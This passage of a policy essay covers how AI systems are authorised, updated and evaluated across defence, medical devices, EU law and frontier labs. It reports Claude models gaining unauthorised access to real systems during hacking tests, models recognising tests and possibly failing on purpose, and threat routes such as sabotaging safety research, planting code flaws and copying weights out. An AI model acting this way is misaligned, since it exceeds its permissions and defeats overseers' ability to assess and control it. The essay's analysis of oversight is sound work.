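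Elsewhere, reciprocity often fails. In a 2016 memo, DoD restated its policy of presuming that officials will accept existing test results, and complained that its components frequently did not even evaluate each other's evidence. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Use of Cybersecurity Reciprocity* examined the practice in 2021, and in May 2024 DoD was still pressing officials to reuse evidence.

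According to Carroll, officials fail to reuse assessments for three reasons. They set incompatible requirements for controls and paperwork, even for similar missions. They cannot search each other's records, so some never learn that a reusable assessment exists. They also gain little by accepting one.

She illustrates this with a hypothetical swarm of AI-enabled drones. An Air Force official authorises it, and an Army unit wants to use it in much the same way. The Army official obtains the documents, struggles with their format, prefers different controls and refuses. The programme manager could appeal to the department's chief information officer, but the unit needs the drones, so the manager prepares new documents for the Army. The swarm also processes raw intelligence, so it needs another authorisation from the intelligence agencies.

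Carroll would reverse the default. For defined classes of system that meet published critical controls, one valid authorisation would permit immediate use across the department, backed by continuous automated attack testing. He would exempt nuclear command systems and some other platforms. This approach suits security flaws, which mostly stay with the software wherever it is used, but it works poorly for accuracy. The second unit could run the desert model over the forest on the first day without anyone checking whether it recognises a truck under snow. Letting only the security evidence carry over, and testing the model on local video before use, would avoid that problem and still save much of the paperwork.

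### A new model inside an approved system

The Department of Defense is strict about a new mission but fairly relaxed about a new model. The computing system that hosts a model needs an authorisation, while the model goes through a process called "Assess Only". The cybersecurity team examines the model's origin and training and the findings of security scans and tests, then adds the results to the host system's file.

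Adding a model to an authorised system typically needs no new authorisation. The authorizing official makes the final decision, and the department's guide recommends a new authorisation if the risk posture has changed. Keeping the existing authorisation is sensible for many updates, since repeating the review of the servers and the network would reveal nothing about the model.

However, the assessment is mainly about security. Suppose a new model passes every scan but mistakes buses for military trucks twice as often as the old one. The servers are as secure as before, so a team that looks only at security could report no change in risk posture, and the official might never consider the question. The guide lists bias, drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change) and degradation among the threats to a model in use. But until the department's AI office and the system's owners set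 performance thresholds, there may be no numerical standard for a worse model to fail.

Replacing the model can change an AI system's behaviour more than moving the system to another base. To deal with this, the team could add a small step to the process, running the old and new models on the same recent inputs and sending the official the cases where they disagree. The official need not be an expert on models to notice that the new one labels as trucks 300 vehicles that the old one labelled as buses.

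### Approving a way of making changes

An ordinary defence authorisation lasts up to three years, while software may change every week. Katie Arrington, then the department's acting chief information officer, compared an authorisation to "a snapshot in time". Builders are supposed to document significant changes and may have to resubmit them, but Carroll says nobody has precisely defined "significant". A programme manager can therefore either release an update and risk a reprimand, or leave soldiers for months without a fix they need.

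In 2018 the authorising official authorised the development pipeline of Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit. Once the pipeline, the automated steps through which the unit writes, checks and releases code, was authorised, validated updates could go out without separate authorisations. In 2024 the department set criteria for this "continuous authorisation", which require a programme to monitor its security controls continuously, actively defend the system against attack, and build security checks into development.

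The FDA's equivalent is the predetermined change control plan, under which Clew may retrain its warning software. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA treats the plan as part of the device's marketing authorisation and expects the builder to set the pass marks in advance. The guidance also covers when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

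| | Continuous authorisation | Change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| What the approver approves | The pipeline and the team's monitoring | The device, and a specific list of future changes with their tests |
| What may change without asking | Updates that pass the pipeline's checks | Only the listed changes |
| Who watches | The programme's own team, which reports to the authorizing official | The builder, which tests each version against the agreed pass marks |

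The continuous authorisation criteria focus more on security than on whether a model's outputs are correct. In July 2025 the Department of Defense was still working out what requirements AI systems would have to meet to qualify.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026) describes an update to Fibresolve made under an FDA plan. Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The paper reports that the updated version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. For subgroups of patients, the new version had to be non-inferior to the previous one, meaning no worse by more than a set margin.

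The fixed targets limit how far small losses can add up over several updates. If a plan only required each version to come within two percentage points of the last, a tool that started with a sensitivity of 80% could pass five updates in a row and end at 70%. With a fixed minimum of 75%, the third update would fail, at 74%. Fibresolve's overall accuracy has that protection, but a subgroup that the builder compares only with the previous version could still lose a little accuracy with each update.

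### Is it better to approve the process?

The argument for approving processes can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. A fixed model loses accuracy as the people and conditions around it change.
2. If every update needs a new approval, builders will update too rarely.
3. An approver can tell in advance which changes are acceptable and which tests would expose a bad one.
4. The builder will run those tests properly, or somebody will notice that it hasn't.
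5. Approvers should therefore approve the process and let the updates through.

*Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2025) argues for the first premise by criticising one-off validation, which assumes that a system stays the same throughout its life. Hospitals clearly change, but that supports regular checks on a model at least as much as it supports updates, since an update can introduce new faults.

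*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) reports that the paperwork and cost of a new EU assessment often lead manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. This is to be expected, because manufacturers pay for the reassessment while patients get much of the benefit. The European Commission has proposed allowing change control plans under the EU's medical device rules.

An approver's ability to judge changes in advance is much less certain. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that plans cover only changes that a builder can foresee when it applies, and that builders of innovative devices often can't foresee them. FDA's 2024 draft guidance for all medical devices also recommended that a plan contain "only a limited number" of changes, according to FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change* (2024). The draft ruled out a change in the use environment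 of a device with alarms for irregular heart rhythms. FDA Law Blog objected that the change seemed unlikely to create a new risk. That may be true of the device's sensors, but FDA was right to want to look at such a change, because the two-hospital example shows how a move can multiply false alarms even when the software works exactly as before.

The last premise depends on someone other than the builder checking. *AEGIS* (2026), a proposal for monitoring medical AI, notes that a gradual decline in accuracy is not a reportable event, so FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture it. It reports that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning by June 2026. Defence has the same weakness. Continuous monitoring has been formally required since 2014, but Carroll finds it one of the least consistently performed parts of the process. Authorizing officials can accept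 the risk of not monitoring an AI system if they document their reasons.

The conclusion therefore holds for narrow, testable changes, such as retraining the same model on newer records for the same patients, but not for a new purpose or setting, where the approver doesn't yet know which test would reveal a problem. For narrow changes, approvers should require a fixed minimum performance for every group that matters and recheck a sample of the builder's tests themselves. In the Gujarat experiment, random rechecks were part of the system that made environmental auditors more truthful.

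### Widening permission in stages

The UK's National Commission has proposed another approach for cases where an approver has too little evidence to permit a system everywhere. MHRA compares it to learner drivers' L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the builder would receive a fuller authorisation once there was evidence from real use that the model was safe and effective. HTN reports that the early users could be healthcare providers that have shown they are ready for AI.

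A regulator could first permit the hospital warning tool only in intensive care at three hospitals. If the tool met its targets there, the regulator could allow it on one general ward at each hospital, then on all their wards, and finally at other hospitals. Hospital B's false alarms would have appeared on one supervised ward before the tool reached thousands of patients. The regulator would also help decide where the tool is used, which an ordinary clearance mostly leaves to the deployer.

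However, the early sites may be better prepared than the later ones. A hospital that can demonstrate its readiness probably has a data team, trained staff and managers who want the project to succeed, while a small hospital with unfilled nursing posts may have none of these. Three good results from well-prepared hospitals would then be poor evidence of how the system will perform in the last and widest stage. The regulator could require every stage after the first to include at least one ordinary hospital, with extra supervision to protect its patients.

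Someone also has to decide beforehand what evidence would justify moving a system up a stage or back one. Without that rule, a temporary permit could become permanent because nobody wants to remove a popular tool. The proposal is still only a recommendation.

### When a change makes a new system

Under the EU's AI Act, some changes to a high-risk system turn it into a new one in law. A "substantial modification" is a change that the builder did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the builder had assessed. The system then needs a new assessment, and a customer that made the change becomes its provider. (A customer that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one falls under the separate rule in Article 25(1)(c).)

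CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then starts using it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the first assessment did not anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification, and the retailer would then have a provider's duties for the tool.

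CERRE also gives four variants that are harder to classify:

| Change | Who makes it | Why it might count |
|---|---|---|
| Use the tool for every job the retailer advertises | Retailer | The assessment covered only entry-level shop jobs |
| Retrain it regularly on the last 12 months of applications | Retailer | Accuracy may shift between groups of applicants |
| Alter the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off | Retailer, in the vendor's own settings | Different people reach the shortlist |
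| Replace the underlying general-purpose model | Vendor | Accuracy may change significantly |

Changing a hiring tool's settings can make it less fair, even though this seems the most harmless kind of change because the code and training data stay the same. Suppose that at the original cut-off the tool shortlists 10 in every 100 men and 9 in every 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.9. If HR lowers the cut-off and the tool shortlists 50 in every 100 men and 35 in every 100 women, more women get interviews, but the ratio falls to 0.7, below the four-fifths threshold that US agencies use. Assessors who tested the tool only at the original cut-off would therefore know little about its fairness at the new one.

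Whether any of these changes requires a new assessment depends largely on what the vendor wrote in its first one. Article 43(4) exempts changes to a system that keeps learning after sale if the vendor planned and documented them in advance. If the vendor assessed the tool for all jobs, with yearly retraining and a stated range of cut-offs, the retailer's changes fall within that assessment and nobody has to repeat it. If it assessed only entry-level jobs at one cut-off, any customer that goes further risks becoming a provider. CERRE therefore describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice that determines who does the later work.

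In a hypothetical case, 30 of a vendor's customers want to use the tool for managers' jobs, and a new assessment would cost each of them €50,000, or €1.5 million in total. The vendor could cover those jobs from the start for €200,000, but the customers would get the savings, so it will probably do this only if it can charge for the wider permission. If it charged each customer €10,000, it would collect €300,000. The vendor would then be €100,000 ahead, and each customer would save €40,000.

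An assessment can also cover uses that nobody has tested. A vendor could write "all job roles" in its documents and test the tool only on shop assistants. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), the Act does not specify how detailed the description of planned changes must be. An assessor should accept a planned change only if the tests covered it or the vendor has committed to a specific test before making it. Otherwise the vendor could sell the tool for use on applicants for managers' jobs without anyone having tested it on them.

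A customer that does become a provider needs technical documents that only the vendor holds. The Act requires the original provider to cooperate closely with the new one and give it reasonable technical access, but CERRE notes that the extent of this duty is unsettled. The customer may not have to repeat every test, because the European Commission's handbook on product rules, the "Blue Guide", says that aspects unaffected by the change need not be tested again.

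A vendor could make 20 updates, each too minor to count as substantial, and end up with a tool quite unlike the one it assessed. CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of updates has together become substantial, and says that the benefit must be weighed against the extra work. The check seems worth that work, since it could be as simple as running the current version and the originally assessed one on the same 1,000 applications once a year.

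Vendors also try out new versions on live customers through A/B tests, which send some users to the new version and the rest to the old one and compare the results. The Act exempts testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a regulated route for real-world tests, with a plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. CERRE finds it unclear whether an A/B test inside an existing service counts as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. That classification makes no difference to an applicant whom the new version rejects, so the vendor should at least have to keep the old version's ranking as a safeguard until it has assessed the new version.

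### Four approved systems in one hospital

All these rules apply to one system at a time. CERRE describes a hospital that uses four AI systems, each from a different vendor and with its own conformity assessment. The hospital's information system passes the output of one to the next.

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days of an operation.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic during the operation, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
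- System C warns ward staff when a patient deteriorates afterwards. It uses a more sensitive alert threshold for A's high-risk patients and a looser one for the rest, to limit false alarms.
- System D helps allocate beds and decide when patients go home, partly from C's output.

The vendor of A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor declared this type of update in advance, so it is unlikely to count as a substantial modification. But B and C now receive scores that mean something slightly different from the scores they were tested with, so they may perform worse even though nobody has changed them.

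In an invented example, the old version of A overstated the risk for older patients, and the new version moves 200 of every 1,000 from the high-risk class to the lower one. C therefore monitors these 200 with its looser threshold, which C's vendor tuned when the lower class contained only patients whom the old A rated as safe. Of the 200, 20 deteriorate on the ward. C detects 12 of them with the looser threshold and would have detected 18 with the sensitive one, so it misses six more patients even though A has become more accurate.

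The nurses also get fewer false alarms, so the hospital might prefer the new arrangement, but nobody has chosen it. B may also suggest less cautious doses for the same 200 patients, and D may recommend sending some of them home because C has not raised an alarm.

Each party can argue that another is responsible. A's vendor followed its plan and may not know that other software reads its scores. C's vendor changed nothing and may not have heard about the update. The hospital connected the four systems but did not alter any of them. CERRE concludes that it is not obvious where the modification took place or how to divide responsibility among the vendors and the operator that links their systems.

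The hospital should own the risk of the combination, because it chose to connect the systems and is the only party that can observe all four. To manage that risk, it needs C's vendor to state which version of A it used in its tests and what range of scores C can handle, and it needs A's vendor to announce each update early enough for the hospital to try it. The hospital can then run the old and new versions of A on last month's patients, count how many change class, and replay C's alerts for them. If A's vendor installs updates without notice, it should own the harm that such a check would have prevented.

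When an AI system exchanges data with another system outside its authorised boundary, the Department of Defense requires an agreement between the two that describes the interaction. The agreement is for security, but a hospital could write a similar one for each connection and add the versions tested, the permitted range of scores and the notice period for updates.

### Who may stop a system, and on what evidence

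Several parties can stop a system after approval, and they see different evidence.

| Who | What they can do | Evidence they usually have |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Withdraw an update or return to the previous version | Complaints and data from many customers, if the customers share them |
| Deployer | Switch the system off | Its own records and its staff's complaints |
| Authorizing official | Withdraw the authorisation, which ends use of the system | Monitoring reports and breaches of conditions |
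| Regulator | Suspend a permit or require corrections | Reports of harm, and what the builder submits |

The deployer is usually the quickest to act, as when the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts. A regulator has wider powers but tends to act after visible harm, as California's DMV did with Cruise. The UK commission wants to narrow this gap with a process for manufacturers to report declining performance and emerging risks.

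Deployers can act sooner if they decide in advance what would make them stop. Suppose 25 patients a month deteriorate on the wards that use the warning tool. When the tool works as it should, its sensitivity is 80%, so it misses about five of them. The hospital decides to suspend the tool after any month with ten or more misses. If nothing is wrong, chance alone will trigger a suspension about once in five years. If the sensitivity has fallen to 60%, the hospital has a 58% chance of suspending the tool in the first month and an 82% chance within two.

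A hospital with five such patients a month would need five months to collect the same evidence. Small hospitals therefore depend on the builder or the regulator to pool results and tell them when to stop using the system. Pooled figures can fail to show a problem in one ward, so each hospital also needs the authority to stop on its own evidence.

Switching off System A can also do harm, because B and C would lose the risk class they depend on, and C may default to its loose threshold for every patient. Before connecting the systems, the surgical hospital should decide what C does without a score from A. Treating every patient as high-risk would be cautious but would bring back the false alarms, so the hospital would also need extra nurses on duty until A returned.

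## Evaluating general-purpose models whose uses are not yet known

The builder of a general-purpose model cannot list all its uses before deciding whether to release it, as the hospital can for its four linked systems. People may use the model for anything from drafting letters to writing software. Most deployers have not bought it yet, and some of the companies that will build products on it do not exist. The builder can forbid some uses in its terms, and under the EU's draft guidelines, a builder that markets a system broadly and excludes nothing in effect accepts the high-risk uses too. But the terms don't show how the model will behave on a task that nobody has thought of.

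A builder can postpone the problem of unknown uses by choosing its first deployers. Anthropic had models of the class it calls Mythos in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks, according to Dario Amodei's reply to a critic, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In the meantime, Anthropic offered the models to a limited set of partners for defensive work. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, which takes the company's word for it, explains that Anthropic feared anyone with a credit card could otherwise use them to find unknown flaws in most of the world's software. For those months Anthropic knew who its deployers were and roughly what they were doing. Working with security firms is a good way to learn about cyber risks, but it could not teach Anthropic much about how the models would treat a patient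 or a job applicant.

### What a capability evaluation can support

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, regardless of its planned use. To draw out its abilities, evaluators typically switch off the safeguards, give the model tools, try many prompts and sometimes train it further on the task. An evaluation in context, such as Hospital B's test of its warning tool, tests one configuration with one group of users for one purpose.

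If evaluators push a model as hard as anyone could and it never produces a working cyberattack, no deployer will get one from it in any context, including those nobody has imagined. If the model succeeds in 40% of attempts, the builder knows that harm is possible but very little about how much to expect. The figures below are invented and cover a million conversations with the same model in each of three settings.

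| | Bank's customer-service assistant | Public chat service | Downloaded copies without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get help with an attack | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts that get past the safeguards | 5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Attempts that succeed, at 40% | 2 | 80 | 400 |

Only the 40% success rate comes from the capability evaluation. The other figures depend on who uses the model and what obstacles they face, and they make the bottom row vary 200-fold across settings. If the success rate were zero, the bottom row would be zero in every setting, and the builder could ignore this harm without knowing anything about its customers.

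No test can show that a success rate is exactly zero. Three hundred attempts without a success rule out only rates above about 1%, and a 1% rate over the 1,000 unblocked attempts would still mean ten successful attacks. The evaluators must also have tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do. A builder that had seen only OpenAI's puzzle scores on the standard harness would have badly underestimated what customers could do with the adapted harness.

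Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result gives little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. A model that recognises a test could also hide an ability by failing on purpose.

The middle rows of the table need separate tests. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic advised developers in November 2026 to measure whether a model's responses raise or lower the likelihood of harm, not just what the model can do. Anthropic also warned against testing with single questions, because people extract harmful information gradually and a model that handles the first message well may fail on the fifth. If a safeguard stops 80% of attempts and the attempts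 are independent, the chance that at least one of five gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

### Is safety a property of a model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that it is not. Their essay, AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, compares the attempt to build a model that nobody can misuse with the attempt to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The argument runs roughly as follows:

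1. Whether an output does harm depends on who uses it and for what.
2. The model usually cannot see who that is or what they will do next.
3. So neither testing nor training the model alone can ensure that it is safe.
4. Defences against misuse should therefore sit mainly outside the model.

An email asking a colleague to check an invoice, for example, may be office work or phishing, and the text can be identical. A mail filter that checks the sender and the link is more likely to stop the fraud than the model that wrote the text.

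The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became the testing nonprofit METR, started from the same fact about users and drew a different lesson. It told NTIA that testing for dangerous behaviour "under the terms of its intended deployment" is insufficient. Its case also has four steps:

1. A builder's statement of intended use does not control what people do with the model.
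2. Those people may be able to fine-tune it and attach widely available tools.
3. A test under the intended terms therefore misses some of what the model can do in their hands.
4. The builder should test for dangerous capabilities with the same access that users could get.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that harm depends on use is strong for emails but much weaker for rare, dangerous knowledge. Very few people have an innocent need for complete instructions for making a weapon that could kill thousands, and there is no equivalent of a mail filter to stop the weapon. Their claim that a model has little information about its context is also weaker than it was. An agent with access to a company's files may find good evidence of whether it is doing a security audit or a break-in, although a criminal can plant false evidence.

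Whether ARC's claim about fine-tuning applies depends on the product. A customer chatting with a bank's assistant can't retrain the underlying model, so a test of that assistant need not assume fine-tuning. But the model's developer might offer fine-tuning later, or someone might steal the model, and the developer has to decide whether to release it before knowing if either will happen.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it or in the deployment, and that choosing between them takes skill. This is right, but it doesn't give the builder a rule for choosing. A workable rule would be to put the safeguard in the model when a single successful misuse could be catastrophic and few legitimate users would miss the ability, and to leave it to the deployment when the same output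 is usually harmless.

The two arguments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can establish that a model is safe by examining the model alone, while ARC wants builders to find out whether a model is dangerous. One can accept both, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour adversarial testing as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. The exception to their rule is an ability the model lacks altogether, which nobody can misuse.

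The builder can therefore set an upper bound on what is possible, and each deployer can measure what is likely in its own setting. In the table, the builder would supply the 40%, and the bank would count the attempts and the share that its safeguards stop. NTIA wanted builders to tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers to report refinements and actual impacts back to builders. Without those reports, the builder's bound does not change after release, even as users find better ways to get results from the model.

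### Openly released weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. When a builder publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, retrain it and remove its refusals. The builder cannot see who uses the model, technically enforce a use restriction or take the weights back.

ARC's argument applies fully here, because the intended deployment hardly limits how the model can be used. A capability evaluation comes closest to testing the released product when evaluators first try to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, since a good refusal rate shows only how the model behaves for people who do not modify it.

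Evaluators also have to allow for methods that nobody has invented yet. When somebody finds better settings for a model that the builder hosts, as OpenAI did in July, the builder can repeat its tests and add safeguards. For a published model, the builder can only repeat the tests, so the model needs a wider margin between what it can do and what would be dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still has some weight. Defences at the target, such as mail filters and software patches, work equally well whether the attacker's model was downloaded or hosted. The extra danger also depends on what attackers can already get. If an equally capable model is free to download, another adds little danger, although each developer can say this about the others' models.

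Open weights help a deployer that wants to test a model in context. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep patients' records on its own computers, examine the model as closely as it likes and run the same version for years, because no supplier can replace it. But the hospital must also monitor the model and fix its faults itself, which a supplier might otherwise have done.

The builder is responsible for the decision to publish a model's weights and cannot undo it. An authorizing official can withdraw permission to use a system, but whoever approves the publication of weights accepts the risk for as long as anybody keeps a copy. The builder can reduce uncertainty about how people will use the model by first hosting it for a few months and watching what customers do, though those customers will not include the people waiting for a version without safeguards.

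### Who decides inside the company

For most releases, the approver is somebody inside the company that built the model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to deploy and accepts any residual risk. The board's safety committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. The framework also covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance what its systems can do.

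Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3 gives the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust veto points on big advances in capability. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and appoints some of the company's directors. Anthropic also reviews a model before internal use begins. Google DeepMind announced in September 2025 that it would extend its safety reviews from external launches to large internal deployments.

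These rules share a weakness because the companies wrote them and can rewrite them. Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's policy as a plan of action more than a set of commitments, since the company can change it at any time. The people with vetoes also mostly work for the company or sit on its board. Anthropic's trustees are the closest to outsiders, and they can order an external review of the company's risk reports. They did not order one for the August 2026 report, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

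### When the builder is also the deployer

Some of the most capable models never go on sale. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its staff "heavily used" an unreleased model, called Model 2, to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic built, evaluated, approved and deployed Model 2 itself.

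When a developer uses its own model internally, the people who decide how to use it can ask the people who trained it and read the logs, which removes the usual gap in knowledge. But internal use also removes every party with a reason to object. No customer can refuse to buy, no regulator has to give permission, and the managers who accept the risk benefit from faster work.

Internal use can still harm outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The same outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. The models ran without the safeguards that protect released versions,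 which is normal for such tests.

A capability evaluation is therefore a deployment too, with its own permissions, oversight and affected people, although the evaluators had scoped it as a harmless exercise. Anthropic found three of the incidents in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts of test runs that might have had internet access. It found the fourth in August, in transcripts that search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others of similar severity.

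A safeguard can also work in a company's customer product but be missing elsewhere in the company. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those filters did not run on about 133 million contractor chats over eleven months, until April 2026. An accurate evaluation of the customer product could still have left out the contractors' use.

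Outside evaluators have begun to look at internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risk of AI agents operating outside their developers' control within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In autumn 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers signed an accord at the White House that commits them to independent external auditors, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

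The companies still control much of what these outsiders see. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", with access like an employee's, and that Anthropic will pay for the work. The two companies already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess. The Gujarat experiment on environmental auditors supports their argument. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts access to their models and free use of them.

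### METR's review of a low-risk claim

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition, describes the position on 15 July and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. Misalignment here roughly means that a model pursues something a reasonable person with full understanding would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, so sloppy code and honest mistakes don't count.

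The claim mainly concerns Model 2 and Mythos 5, the most capable released models, and Anthropic makes separate arguments for internal and external use. It considers catastrophe less likely from customers' use than from its own. That makes sense because most of the routes to harm it examines require access to Anthropic's own systems. These routes include a model sabotaging safety research, planting weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models and copying itself out of the company.

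Simplified, the argument has four steps:

1. Today's models are poor at hiding what they are doing.
2. Severe misalignment across many settings would therefore probably have shown up in tests or in everyday use.
3. Misalignment that appears only in particular contexts probably does little harm, and monitoring would probably catch a serious attempt.
4. The risk from these models, in these uses, is therefore low.

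The claim about hiding matters most because, according to Zvi, Anthropic concedes that several other steps would fail without it. Zvi thinks the claim is probably true for now. He is more sceptical about monitoring, because Anthropic did not notice the test runs with internet access until trouble at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. The claim about particular contexts is also hard to test, because the tests may leave out the setting in which the misalignment appears.

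In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

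METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

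So METR accepted the conclusion but doubted much of the argument for it. It had done the same in May, when it reviewed the February report's claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the claim if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests showing that the model could not do the research.

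The argument that a model lacks the ability to cause harm is convincing as long as it remains true, and it covers uses that nobody has studied. But every improvement in the models weakens it. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, the 97 days between 15 July and METR's October review brought roughly as much progress as six months had a year earlier. If limited ability was the main reason for the low rating, readers in October needed to know whether that reason still applied to the models Anthropic was using by then.

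The same difficulty affected Anthropic's warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic's August report put it below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. If a company waits until it observes a dangerous capability, the model may already be in use.

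Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that anyone can yet do much better. In Cotra (2026), *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months. She adds that training may simply have taught the models to pass the companies' alignment benchmarks.

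A claim about present models can still be useful if it has an end point. Anthropic came close to this in 2025 when, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it argued that its estimate of very low sabotage risk for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. A better version would name the models, their permitted internal uses, the monitoring in place and the test result that would end the claim, such as a given success rate at hiding a forbidden action from a monitor. When a model reaches that result, someone with the power to stop internal use should have to make a new decision without waiting for the next report.

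### What the EU code and California's law require

The EU's AI Act puts duties on builders of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk, even if they publish the weights. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. The code is voluntary, as the European Commission explains, but the duties are binding. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce the duties from 2 August 2026, including by demanding that a builder restrict or withdraw a model.

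According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a builder that signs the code must assess the risk before a major deployment decision, such as releasing a new model in the EU or significantly updating one. The assessment must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation of people. The builder must also tell the EU's AI Office how people use the model and how it expects them to use it, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models, so a regulator gets some information about internal use. But these duties apply only when a builder places a model on the EU market, so a model like Model 2 that never leaves the company probably falls outside them.

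California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, directly addresses internal use. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess the risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

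The framework must explain how the developer manages the risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also explain how the developer reviews its assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish the intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a summary of its risk assessment. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

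Because the law holds a developer to the framework it writes, the developer has a reason to promise little. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, complained that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its scaling policy contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to Zvi, Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility and said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one California passed. Flexibility is a fair reason to leave technical details open, but the framework should still state who must approve internal use and what evidence that person needs.

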